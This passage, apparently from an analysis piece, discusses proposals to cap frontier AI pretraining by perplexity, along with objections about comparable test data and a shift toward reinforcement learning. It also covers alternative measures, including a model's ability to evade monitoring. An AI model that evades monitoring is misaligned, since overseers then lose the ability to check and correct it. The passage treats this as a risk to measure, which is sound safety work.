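Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, but the companies would still need to test on the same text. OpenAI's test data is its own private code, and if it published the code, other companies might train their models on it. For now, only the slopes of the companies' curves are comparable.

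A limit that stopped developers from improving pretraining would also give them more reason to push reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica notes that Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the wait to find better training methods, then advance faster once the limit was lifted.

These objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki didn't propose one. A sharp fall in perplexity would still be a good reason to run more tests before using a model widely, though a steady value wouldn't justify skipping them.

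Kaplan would rather track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would catch models like o3, which perplexity misses. But a capability index depends on benchmarks that can saturate, and METR found the evidence on research speed hard to interpret even when working inside Anthropic.
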